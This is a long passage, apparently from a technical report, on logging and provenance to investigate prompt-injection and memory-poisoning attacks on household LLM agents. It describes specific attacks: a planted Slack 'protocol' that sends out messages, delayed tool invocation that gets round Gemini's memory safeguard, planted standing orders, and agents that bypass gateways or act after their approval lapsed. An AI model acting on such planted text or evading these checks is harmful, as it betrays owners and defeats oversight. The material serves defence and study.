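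Origin maps how data can flow through the source code and groups functions by what they do, such as reading outside data, recalling stored information or assembling the prompt. The analyst first asks which data could have passed between two groups, then traces a path between particular variables. This led to the correct entry point in all eight incidents, which covered five applications. Five incidents took two queries and the other three took four. The first queries cut the part of the map that the analyst had to consider by 64 to 94 per cent. These are good results, but in the case studies the researchers used the tool themselves, and eight incidents are too few to show how well it would work for others.

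Origin wouldn't solve the household's case, because Cai and colleagues designed it for applications whose source code fixes the order of the main steps, and they exclude agents like OpenClaw. In OpenClaw, the model chooses the next tool during the run, so the source code shows which tools could have brought in the invitation but not which one did.

If GPT-Researcher had also logged each document's file location just before loading it, the user could have removed the poisoned file from a collection of hundreds. Cai and colleagues note that developers often leave out such entries because they can't predict which calls a new kind of attack will use, or turn off detailed logging to save resources or protect privacy.

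A household agent should record every time text enters the model's context, including when the software inserts a file without a tool call. Each entry should identify the function that fetched the text, the exact item and version, and the run that received it. Monday's log would then show that the calendar tool had loaded the invitation into the briefing run, and Thursday's would show which version of the household orders the software had inserted before the agent opened the shutters.

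## Whether influence on an action shows that it was unauthorised

With good records and a replay, an investigator could show that the invitation caused Monday's change to the household orders. The four views differ on what that would prove. Some researchers treat such outside influence as the sign of an attack, so a log of what influenced each action would be enough to detect one. Others argue that the investigator also needs a separate record of what the owner allowed.

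### The case for relying on influence

Attackers can word an instruction in many ways, but an injection succeeds only if it changes what the agent does. He and colleagues give an example of planted text that reads like office procedure. It says that once a new colleague has joined, a "protocol" requires the agent to collect the messages from all Slack channels and send them to an outside website for an audit. It contains no phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", and it got past PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions. A test of influence doesn't depend on the wording, because the agent wouldn't have sent the messages without the text.

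In ordinary work, He and colleagues argue, the user's request is the main cause of a tool call, and outside content supplies facts and details. In an attack, the outside content must also prompt the call itself. Kim and colleagues found a matching pattern when they measured how much each item in the context supported a sensitive action. In harmless runs, the user's request generally gave the most support. In successful attacks, the request's support collapsed and that of one piece of outside text rose sharply, which they call a "dominance shift". An investigator can look for this shift without a list of what the owner permits, which helps in a household where nobody has written one.

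### The transfer to Alice

Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The number has to influence the transfer, because the agent can't pay her without it. But the user chose Alice, and the tool's output doesn't authorise a payment to anyone else. If planted text makes the agent pay Mallory instead, outside content has again determined the account number.

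Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Influence Is Not Authority*. They first checked whether harmless benchmark tasks involve such lookups by examining 29 sensitive actions from 25 tasks. The user's request outweighed outside content in 75.0 per cent of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, but in 16.7 per cent of cases where the agent had to get it from a tool.

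They then built 24 matched cases, six for each of four actions: adding someone to a calendar event, adding a user to Slack, sending money and sending an email. The cases produced 96 conditions. Within each comparison, they kept the user's permission, the required value, the exact action and its intended effect the same, and changed only whether the value came from the user's request or from a legitimate tool. In a separate comparison, they made the action unauthorised, for example by replacing Alice with Mallory.

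The models Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B scored the actions using CausalArmor's method of removing one item at a time. A lower score means that more of the support for the action came from outside content, which makes the action look more like an attack.

| Result | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift when a tool supplied the value instead of the user | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Cases in which this made the action look more like an attack | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
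| Average difference between the unauthorised action and the authorised one | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which the unauthorised action looked more like an attack | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases in which the harmless change moved the score farther | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

On average, a harmless change of source moved the score farther than a real breach of authorisation, although individual cases split much more evenly under Gemma. The scores contain information about attacks, since unauthorised actions scored worse overall. They also measure influence correctly, since the value whose source changed accounted for 99.7 per cent of the movement under Llama and 96.4 per cent under Gemma.

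No cut-off cleanly separated authorised actions from unauthorised ones. A cut-off that flagged none of the 96 harmless conditions caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. CausalArmor's default cut-off of zero caught 36 with Llama and 44 with Gemma, but it also flagged 41 and 53 of the harmless conditions, respectively.

A monitor that reads the influential text and applies written rules to it may do better, but only in some circumstances. Ahad and colleagues tested one such monitor, AgentWatcher. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 24 actions in each group.

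### What AttriGuard blocked

Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard, which compares each call with a rerun on softened text and sends some differences to a judge model. They ran authorised and unauthorised actions through it 240 times each.

| Outcome | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Passed because the rerun matched | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the judge | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 | 86 |
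| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judge blocked 85.1 per cent of the unauthorised actions it received and 66.3 per cent of the authorised ones, but it received fewer unauthorised actions. Overall, AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions 10.8 percentage points less often than authorised ones. The 95 per cent interval for the matched difference runs from 36.3 points less to 14.6 points more. This interval includes zero, so the test doesn't establish which kind AttriGuard blocks more often. The test also doesn't explain why the reruns reproduced so many unauthorised calls.

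AttriGuard did better when agents carried out 14 tasks from start to finish. With conflicting text in the context, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defence and 2 of 70 with it. The researchers had predicted that AttriGuard would reduce authorised outcomes more when the text conflicted, but the opposite happened. Individual blocks could still do harm. After AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 runs, but it never did so after any of the nine authorised proposals that AttriGuard blocked.

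The 24 cases don't show how often these situations arise, because Ahad and colleagues built them so that the source could change cleanly. They also gave the scoring models the unauthorised actions instead of waiting for an agent to choose them. CausalArmor's code was not available, so they rebuilt its score from the published description. Their live runs used one fixed conflicting instruction, with no attacker adapting it. The percentages may therefore not carry over to other agents, but the point about Alice doesn't depend on them, because an action that needs a value from a tool will always show the tool's influence.

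### How the defences' designers could reply

Kim and colleagues could reply that a flag from CausalArmor makes another model remove instructions from the suspicious text while keeping the facts, rather than blocking the action. The agent then tries again, so Alice should still get her money. A false flag mostly adds delay. In Ahad and colleagues' rebuilt version, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered this cleaning, which took about 2.4 seconds on average. Kim and colleagues also advise against using CausalArmor alone, and recommend combining it with narrow tool permissions and explicit confirmation of risky actions.

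AttriGuard weakens commands but leaves facts in place, so Alice's number is still available in the rerun, as He and colleagues could point out. In their tests, the defence reduced the completion of harmless tasks by only about 3 per cent overall, although the reduction was roughly 20 per cent for Llama 3.3 on travel tasks, some of which took 18 tool calls. They excluded fully delegated tasks and others beyond the defence's aims from one benchmark, but this removed only 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases.

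AttriGuard still covers partial delegation. He et al. give the example of a user who asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page may legitimately decide between Alice and Bob, but an email to Carol would give it more influence than the user allowed.

These are good replies for a defence. But a user may allow a page to determine one recipient and not another, and only the user's request shows where the limit is. He and colleagues already define a suspicious call in terms of influence "beyond what is warranted by" the user's task, and their judge model compares the call with that task. AttriGuard therefore depends on a judgement about authority, which an investigator would need to find in the log.

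### A separate field for authority

The action record should therefore keep influence and authority in separate fields. Code should fill the authority field with a reference to a request, a particular version of a standing order, or an approval. Here is an invented record of the payment to Alice:

```
action      pay $40 to account 5521
influence   bank payee list (account number); owner's message 118 (payee, amount)
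authority   request: owner's message 118, "send Alice $40"
check       payee list gives 5521 as Alice's account: passed
```

If the agent had paid Mallory, the authority field might contain the same reference, but the check would fail.

The model can suggest which request covers a call, as long as code confirms that the request exists, came from the owner and covers the call. Code can compare tools, targets, amounts and times, but it can check little against a standing order written in ordinary prose, like those in OpenClaw, so the owner would have to confirm a more exact scope when creating the order, such as "living-room and kitchen shutters, 10:00 to 12:00". If a model judges the match instead, the field should record that. If no authority is found, the field should contain "none found" instead of being left blank. A standing order should count only in a version that the owner approved,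 because otherwise an attacker could authorise actions by planting text in the orders file.

### Checking authority at the moment of the action

A genuine approval may not cover what the agent then does. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories about such failures in three agent products, 13 of them in OpenClaw. The developers have since fixed all 17. In 12 cases, the product went beyond the approval from the start, for instance by running a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In all 17 cases, a log entry reading "approved by owner" would have misled an investigator.

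Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, in which an action needs a complete and current justification at the moment it takes effect. The justification has up to five parts. The failures in this table are invented examples involving an approval to copy one file to the shared folder.

| Part | What the software checks | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live permission covers this exact action | The owner has withdrawn the approval |
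| Premises | The facts behind the permission still hold | Outsiders can now open the folder |
| Dependencies | Any required earlier steps are complete | A virus scan is still running |
| Binding | The action is the one that the permission describes | The agent is copying a different file |
| Eligibility | This run may still act | The owner has cancelled the run |

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live. If software checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version, it will find both, even though no live approval covers version 8. The authority field should therefore refer to one complete justification. For a standing "always allow" rule, the software has to derive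 permission for each action from a recorded scope that covers all the action's inputs.

Santos-Grueiro's tests suggest that this check shouldn't be left to the agent's model. In 36 runs per model, an approval or another condition changed partway through the task. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, the figures fell to one and zero. CommitGate, the software Santos-Grueiro wrote to perform the check, added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. It prevented all the unauthorised changes in the tests, but the tests used the same rule as CommitGate to decide which changes were unauthorised. The result shows that a service can enforce its stated policy, though the policy may omit something important.

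AuthGraph, described in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), also checks where an action's details came from. A planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, so planted text can't reach it. The model lists the expected tool calls and the tools that may supply each sensitive value. In one example, an agent has to book a flight and a hotel, and a planted hotel listing contains the flight code EVIL-123. AuthGraph allows flight codes only from the flight search, which didn't return EVIL-123, so it flags the booking. The same kind of rule would allow Alice's account number to come from the payee list but not from an incoming email.

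AuthGraph cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 40 to 1 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, and the agent completed 76 per cent of its tasks. AuthGraph doesn't cover requests such as "do what the email says", or cases where the attacker has altered the permitted source. For a scheduled household job, the planner would have to work from standing instructions approved by the owner.

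### Rules for finding suspicious actions

With separate fields, software can search the log for suspicious actions. Each of these rules would also raise false alarms.

| Flag an action if | Example it would catch | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Code found no valid authority | A briefing run changes the household orders | The agent closes a window because rain has started; the software failed to link a spoken request to the action |
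| It falls outside the scope of the standing order | The agent copies files under an order to air the rooms | The agent reads a humidity sensor first; the order omits a new shutter |
| Only untrusted content supplied the target | The agent pays Mallory's account | The agent replies to a new correspondent or pays a plumber's first invoice |
| The stated reason conflicts with the trigger | The model gives "as you just asked" as its reason in a run that a timer started | The agent is finishing yesterday's request, or the model's wording is careless |

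The rule about missing authority needs a policy on learned patterns. If the agent turns off the lights at eleven because the owner once enabled automatic actions, the code checking this rule has to treat that setting as authority for the lights, or it will raise an alarm every night. The scope rule needs a list of harmless supporting steps.

The target rule would flag the payment to Alice unless the software had information about which sources could supply account numbers. It would also miss actions without a target, such as clearing the agent's memory.

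A conflict between the stated reason and the trigger is the weakest sign. Planted text can dictate a reason that matches the trigger, as "scheduled airing, per household orders" matched Thursday's timer. OpenClaw's heartbeat prompt also arrives as a user message, so the model could mistakenly write that the user had asked for something. This rule is better for deciding which entries to read first than for sending alerts.

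### Two hundred actions a day

Even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In an invented example, a household's agent takes 200 actions a day, and over 100 days one injection succeeds, causing four unauthorised actions. A rule flags 95 per cent of unauthorised actions and 2 per cent of harmless ones. The table compares applying the rule to every action with applying it only to ten sensitive actions a day, such as opening doors or shutters, copying files and changing standing orders.

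| Over 100 days | All actions | Sensitive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Unauthorised | 4 | 3 |
| Unauthorised and flagged | 3.8 | 2.85 |
| Harmless and flagged | 400 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 12.5% |

If the rule applied to every action, the owner would get about four false alarms a day and would probably soon ignore them. Applying it only to sensitive actions would reduce this to one every five days, but it would then miss the misleading notification.

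The invented error rate is not especially pessimistic. Agent-Sentry allowed 95.1 per cent of harmless runs in the test that produced its headline figures, so it stopped about one in 20. If the household's 200 actions came from 40 runs, it would get about two false alarms a day at that rate.

False alarms matter less once the owner knows that something has gone wrong. Someone investigating what happened with the shutters on Thursday has only a few days of entries to examine, and can use the same rules to rank them.

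### Whether to block the action instead

For actions that nobody can undo, all this effort should go into prevention. An accurate alarm can't retrieve the occupancy history once an outsider has it, and few households have anyone watching a log.

However, code can use the same fields to stop an action before it happens. To fill in the authority field, it has to look for a request, order or approval that covers the call. If it looks before running the tool and finds none, it can refuse the call or ask the owner. CommitGate and AuthGraph both check at this point. Most of the work is defining scopes and recording approvals, which the household needs for prevention as much as for the log.

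A false block can leave the owner's job undone, as happened with all nine authorised proposals that AttriGuard stopped, whereas a false flag in a log takes only a moment to dismiss. A household could refuse sensitive actions that have no valid authority or exceed their scope, ask the owner when only untrusted content supplied the target, and just log a reason that conflicts with the trigger.

Prevention can also fail without anyone noticing. The products in Santos-Grueiro's 17 advisories already had approvals or other permission rules. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, the software could skip the check on the agent's next calls after blocking one. This happened to 18 of 168 sensitive calls, two of which led to the unauthorised outcome. Each action record should therefore show whether the check ran and, if so, its result, and the log should include refused calls.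 If the software had refused Monday's change to the household orders, the log entry could have led the owner to the invitation three days before the shutters opened.

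## Tracing standing orders, memories and habits that were themselves planted

An outsider can trick an agent into writing a standing order. When the agent later follows that order, it can correctly cite it as the reason for its action, because the order exists and covers what the agent did. If the investigator traces the action only as far as the order, the attack looks like authorised work.

If an action traces back to a standing order, the investigator can reasonably stop there if the owner approved the order's exact text, since the purpose of a standing order is that nobody has to ask again. Otherwise, the investigator has to trace the order to the run that wrote it and find out what the agent had read by then. The same applies to memories, scheduled jobs and learned patterns.

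### Planted in one run, followed in another

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in something an agent stores and reads again in later runs. In the first phase, the agent reads outside text during an ordinary task and saves something from it. In the second, a later run, the agent loads what it saved and acts on it. By then, the attacker may no longer be active and the original email or web page may no longer exist. Cai and colleagues note that an attacker sometimes plants the content outside the application, for instance by editing a stored document directly, so only the second phase can be observed.

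In 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that memories could be planted in ChatGPT. OpenAI classed his first report as a safety issue, not a security issue, and closed it, according to TechSpot. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) says he filed a second report a month later with a working demonstration. In it, a planted memory made the macOS app send everything the user typed, and everything ChatGPT answered, to an outside server. Rehberger's own account, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, adds that this continued in future chats. OpenAI then closed the route used to send the data out. Rehberger warned that a website could still make ChatGPT store memories after the fix, according to the security vendor Vulcan Cyber.

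Rehberger published a similar attack on Google's Gemini in February 2025, which the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists as *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). Google had trained Gemini not to change its long-term memory because of instructions in a document. He got round this by delaying the change until the user said or did something they were likely to say or do anyway, as in the attack on the windows. Gemini then remembered the user as a 102-year-old who believed the earth was flat.

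Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. One reason Google gave, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, was that the attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document. The attacker doesn't need to do this when an agent reads incoming mail on a schedule.

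### Agents that read and save unasked

OpenClaw's periodic heartbeat turn originally ran in the same session as the owner's conversation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, tested how this affects the agent's memory. Their agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, read a post during a heartbeat on a replica of a social network for AI agents. The post contained a false claim, such as a recommendation for a vulnerable version of a program, but no hidden instructions. After some unrelated conversation, the user asked the agent to save its notes, in wording that ranged from weak to strong. The researchers then opened a new session and asked a question that the claim was relevant to.

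| What the user said about saving | False claim saved | Later answer misled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| A polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% |
| A direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% |
| A request to review the session and save useful findings to the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% |

The last column is for agents without web search. With web search, the bottom figure fell to 42.2 per cent. The results cover one small model, a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, and posts that appeared to be written by a moderator and that every commenter endorsed. A fix proposed in February 2026 removes heartbeat turns from the transcript when they have nothing to report, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the two kinds of work could still share a session.

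In every successful case, the user's request to save triggered the write, though the user had never seen the post. The agent also tended to lose the source, so a stranger's claim later came back as its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering".

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) attacked a live OpenClaw agent connected to real Gmail and Stripe accounts in two phases. They first tried to plant text in its memory file, its profile of the owner, and its instruction files, including AGENTS.md, where standing orders usually go. Then, in a separate session, they gave it a prompt that could lead to one of 12 harmful outcomes, such as an improper refund. They counted only harm that the agent caused without first asking for confirmation.

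| Model | Harm with nothing planted | Instruction or profile change accepted | Harm once it was there | Memory change accepted | Harm once it was there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 93.1% | 100% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 85.4% | 91.5% | 99.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 96.2% | 76.2% | 100% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 65.4% | 60.8% | 87.5% | 60.0% |

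The researchers sent their prompts over Telegram, which owners use, so the acceptance rates may be higher than they would be for text hidden in an invitation. The harm rates matter more to an investigator, because once a false rule was in the file, even the most resistant model usually acted on it.

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which the planted text came from outside, in emails, chat posts, forum threads and marketplace listings. One email contained a fake routing rule that added an extra recipient to later messages. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this attack worked in 80 per cent of trials when a user prompted the agent to read the email, and in 60 per cent when the agent read it on a schedule. Each time, the agent also finished the task the user had given it, so there was no failure for the user to notice. Across four scenarios and four models, the attacks succeeded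 in 372 of 480 trials.

### Why a planted line is hard to see

OpenClaw loads its workspace files into every session, so a planted line is in the context of every later run. These include hundreds in which nothing goes wrong, so the line's presence doesn't make the run that went wrong look unusual. Nothing distinguishes the line from the owner's own instructions in the same files. Ma and colleagues put an unrequested writing convention into the agent's memory, and the agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks. The agent never followed the convention when the user's instruction contradicted it, but owners can only contradict a rule they know about.

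The stored records make it difficult to recover what a file contained at a given time. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined the disk of a computer running OpenClaw after each of a series of actions. An investigator can rebuild earlier versions of a file from the agent's own edits, which the session transcripts contained, but the transcripts did not include edits made outside the agent's tools. OpenClaw sometimes kept a list of the files it had inserted, but the list gave only their names, locations and lengths, and it could be out of date.

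Edits to the memory file from outside the agent are a realistic risk. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a skill (an add-on that teaches the agent a task) that appends text to the memory file without involving the agent, so the transcript would contain no record of the write.

A list of operations also isn't enough to trace memories that the agent looks up during a run. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes two sessions with the same log, in which the agent recalls a fact, drafts an email and sends it. In one session, the recalled fact is a poisoned rule about where to send mail. In the other, the fact is harmless, and a rule inserted by the surrounding software determines the recipient. An investigator can tell the sessions apart only if the log identifies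 what the agent recalled.

### A record for every write

The remedy is to treat each change to a standing order, memory or schedule as an action with its own record. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) notes that OWASP, a body that publishes software security guidance, already advises developers to attach provenance to every memory write. For the household orders, the record of Monday's change might look like this, followed by the reference that Thursday's actions would carry:

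```
write       household orders, version 8 (replaces version 7)
hash        4c1e...
change      added lines 21-23
written by  agent, in run r204 (job "morning briefing")
had read    context list c204, 14 items
approval    none found

relied on   household orders, version 8, lines 21-23
```

The hash is a short code computed from the text. Changing even one character produces a different code, so the investigator can confirm that a stored copy is the version the agent used. The text can't be recovered from the hash, so the recorder must also keep each version. Before every run, the recorder should hash the current file and compare the result with the last recorded hash. If they differ, something changed the file without going through the recorder, and the recorder should save the new version with its author as "unknown".

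Recording only the author of each version can credit lines to the wrong author. Suppose the owner opens the file on Tuesday, corrects a spelling mistake elsewhere and saves it as version 9. The owner is now the latest author, although the agent wrote lines 21 to 23. The recorder must therefore track authorship line by line, as programmers' version-control systems do. For the same reason, saving the file shouldn't count as approving all of it.

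Code must fill in these fields because models can't reliably identify where a piece of text came from when several sources share a context, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). The problem gets worse when models write summaries. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), models from three families condensed outside content into memories, and the summaries removed or weakened the signs of its low authority in 87 to 100 per cent of cases.

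A digital signature doesn't show that an order was planted, because the agent really did write it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) makes this point against systems that check only signatures. Its own record includes a signature, but also names the writer, gives hashes of the original source and of the context at the time of writing, and lists the earlier entries from which the new one derives.

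Scheduled jobs need versions too, because an attacker could change a job's message or time without changing the standing order. The record of a run should therefore cite the versions of both the job and the order.

One could instead forbid the agent to change these files. Wang, Tu and colleagues instructed agents to be cautious and wait for the owner's approval. This cut the share of malicious changes that went through from 87 to 5 per cent on average, but it also cut the share of legitimate changes from 100 to about 6 per cent. Part of the drop in legitimate changes may be due to agents waiting for an answer, as instructed, but the models also showed little ability to tell legitimate changes from malicious ones. Requiring approval makes sense for standing orders and schedules, which change rarely, but it would remove much of the benefit of everyday memories.

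### Who wrote this, and what had they read?

With these records, the investigator can run a backward query:

1. Find the exact version and lines that the action relied on.
2. Find the write that introduced those lines, and the run that made it.
3. List what was in the agent's context when it made the write.
4. If the likely source is something the agent wrote earlier, repeat from step 2.

The query ends at a person's message, an item from outside, or a gap.

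Tracing authority and tracing influence can end in different places. Suppose the agent had shown the owner the three new lines on Monday, and the owner had approved them without knowing that they came from an invitation. The trace of authority would end at that approval, while the trace of influence would continue back to the invitation. The owner would probably want to withdraw the approval after learning where the lines came from.

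Step 3 may still leave 14 candidates, and the investigator needs the methods already described, such as a replay without the invitation, to choose among them. Finding an order that nobody gave also does not prove an attack. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which models that write memories recorded permissions nobody had granted, even in runs without an attacker.

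### What else came from this text?

Once the investigator has found the planted text, a forward query lists everything that descends from it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) gives an exact definition. Each stored item has parents, the earlier items from which the agent wrote it, and its ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. The lineage closure of a set of items F is

```
Cl(F)  =  F  plus every item with an ancestor in F
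```

In the paper's example, Alice tells her agent on Monday that her new door code is 74200. That evening, the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate note that Alice has a new code. On Tuesday, it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. The closure of her message contains the message, the summary, the note and the profile. Deleting only the message would leave the code in any of the other three that repeat it.

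The same query works for a planted instruction, but it should start from the invitation as well as the instruction, because the agent may have saved something else from the invitation on Monday. It should also include actions, so that the owner learns that the occupancy history was copied. The owner should check scheduled jobs early. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) warns that an attacker with enough access can use altered scheduled tasks to regain control after the owner has closed the original way in.

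Broad links make the closure too large. The Monday summary has all of Monday's messages as parents, so it appears in the closure of every one, even those it doesn't mention. Ouyang and Hou give each link a weight for its estimated influence and treat an item as tainted only if every link back to an outside source exceeds a cut-off. This can miss items at the end of long chains. In their example, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before, so the fifth has a weight of about 0.22. A cut-off of 0.3 would end the trace there, and they recommend 0.10 for chains of that length. A low cut-off suits investigators, because an unnecessary check does less harm than a missed descendant.

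Removing the entries that the query finds is harder than listing them. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test with 30 hostile entries of five kinds in an agent's memory. The best of seven recovery procedures deleted every entry whose recorded source was untrusted. It scored 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that combines removing the hostile entries, keeping the useful ones and preventing the hostile ones from coming back. It removed four of the five kinds. The fifth kind was an instruction embedded in an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source, and no automatic procedure removed any of these without destroying useful memories. The project's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

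Three planted lines in a file of genuine orders pose much the same problem. Reverting to version 7 would remove them, but also any later changes the owner had made. If the system records who wrote each line, the owner can delete those three and keep the rest.

The owner should also get an honest account of the repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends stating which descendants have been repaired and tested, which remain out of reach, and what is still uncertain.

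### Patterns with many small causes

A learned pattern can't be traced to a single write, because the agent may have picked it up from a dozen events, none of which would have been enough alone. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system that runs on the user's machine, stores the creator and full change history with each memory, and keeps learned patterns in a separate database. Patterns need a history too, with a reference to each observation and the channel it came through, because nobody can separate the sources later if the agent stores only a total.

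In this invented record, the agent treats something as a pattern if it sees evidence of it on at least 10 of the last 20 weekdays.

```
pattern     living-room shutters open around 11:00 on weekdays
for         12 days: 7 wall-switch presses, 5 calendar entries "airing"
against     8 days
outsiders   can write to: calendar
```

The five calendar entries came through a channel that accepts invitations from strangers, but a relative may have added them. The investigator should check who sent each one, then work out whether the pattern would exist without the entries.

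| Evidence used | Days for | Share | Pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12 of 20 | 60% | Yes |
| Any one observation removed | 11 of 20 | 55% | Yes |
| Calendar entries removed, their days counted against | 7 of 20 | 35% | No |
| Calendar entries removed, their days left out | 7 of 15 | 47% | No |

Testing the 12 observations one at a time would clear them all, so the investigator has to remove all the observations from one source together. With a threshold of 40 per cent instead of 50, the last two rows would lead to opposite answers, and choosing between them depends on what happened in the house on those five days, which isn't in the record.

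It is also unclear how much of the pattern to attribute to the calendar. Removing any three of the 12 observations leaves nine, one short of the ten days needed, so three of the wall-switch presses were as necessary as three of the calendar entries. Dividing the credit by Shapley value among the 12 observations gives the calendar five-twelfths, or 42 per cent. Dividing it between the two sources gives the calendar half, because neither source reaches ten days alone. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows that anyone intended to create the pattern.

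This arithmetic assumes a fixed counting rule. If a language model noticed the pattern while reading its notes, the investigator would have to rerun the model with different observations removed. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues propose this kind of removal and replay to measure how many real dependencies a record captures, but the measure has no agreed definition. Twelve observations have 4,096 possible combinations, so running each combination 20 times would take 81,920 runs. Removing observations by source would take only a few dozen. Researchers also have methods for estimating how individual training examples affected a trained model, but whether those would give useful answers about a household habit is a guess.

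An attacker can easily fake repetition. In the heartbeat study, agreement among the commenters misled agents more than the apparent rank of the post's author, and one person can open many accounts. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this "manufactured corroboration". Under its rule, a memory can gain authority only from several independent trusted sources or from the user's fresh approval of the particular action. Five invitations from strangers would then add no authority, even if they all came under different names. Seven presses of a switch in one house might not count as several independent sources either, in which case the agent would have to ask the owner, as OpenClaw does before it schedules a repeated task.

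Once the agent starts opening the shutters, its actions can become evidence for the pattern. After four weeks, the latest 20 weekdays would all support it, and the calendar entries would no longer be counted. The recorder should label the agent's actions so that they don't count as new evidence, and keep the 12 original observations for as long as the pattern is in use.

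## Whether the log can be trusted, and how much of it to keep

A history of every standing order is useful only if the agent that followed the orders couldn't rewrite it. The same records also document daily life in the household, which gives the people who live there a reason to delete them. An investigator who may need to replay a run would prefer a complete and permanent log, but *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, recommends keeping only the evidence that an investigation requires.

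### Who writes the log

The recorder can be in four places. The last column assumes that planted text has taken over the agent and that the agent can run commands on the host computer.

| Recorder | What it can observe | What the hijacked agent could alter |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Whatever the model reports | Everything, even without access to the host |
| The gateway that handles its tool calls | Each call that passes through, with its settings | The whole log if the gateway is on the same computer; on another computer, only what it sends to the gateway |
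| The operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The recorder and its files, if the agent has administrator rights |
| The devices or their hub | Commands received and the resulting state | The hub's history, if the agent's account can delete it |

An agent can keep its own log by writing notes to a file, but injected text can influence those notes as easily as it influenced Thursday's notification.

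A gateway is a program between the agent and its tools that decides whether each call may go ahead, and sometimes carries it out. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the gateway on a separate computer for which the agent has no credentials. The gateway logs each decision before it answers, so planted text can change what the agent requests but can't alter the record of the request. The log misses any call that doesn't go through the gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in command, file and web tools of two agent programs switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. By default, the gateway also only grants or refuses permission, so a log entry shows that a call was allowed but not whether it was carried out.

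*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records the agent from the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the core of the system. One reads the agent's requests to the model provider before they are encrypted and the replies after they are decrypted. Another records which programs the agent starts, including any that those programs start in turn, along with the files they open and the connections they make. AgentSight then matches the two records by which program started which, when events happened, and shared details such as file names. This covers actions that the agent's own software misses, since a single shell command can launch a script that does many other things.

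Recording slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9 per cent in a test of three tasks, each run three times. The slowdown was 3.4 per cent for studying a code repository, 4.9 per cent for writing code and 0.4 per cent for compiling a project. In another test, a hidden prompt on a web page made a coding agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, which ran from the fetching of the page to the transfer of the file. Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries they monitor as tamper-proof, but they did not test an agent with administrator rights, which could stop the recorder. Li and colleagues also point out that low-level events alone can't show whether the user or planted text caused an action.

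A shutter controller or a hub such as Home Assistant can show that the shutters moved but not why, and it has no record of the copied file.

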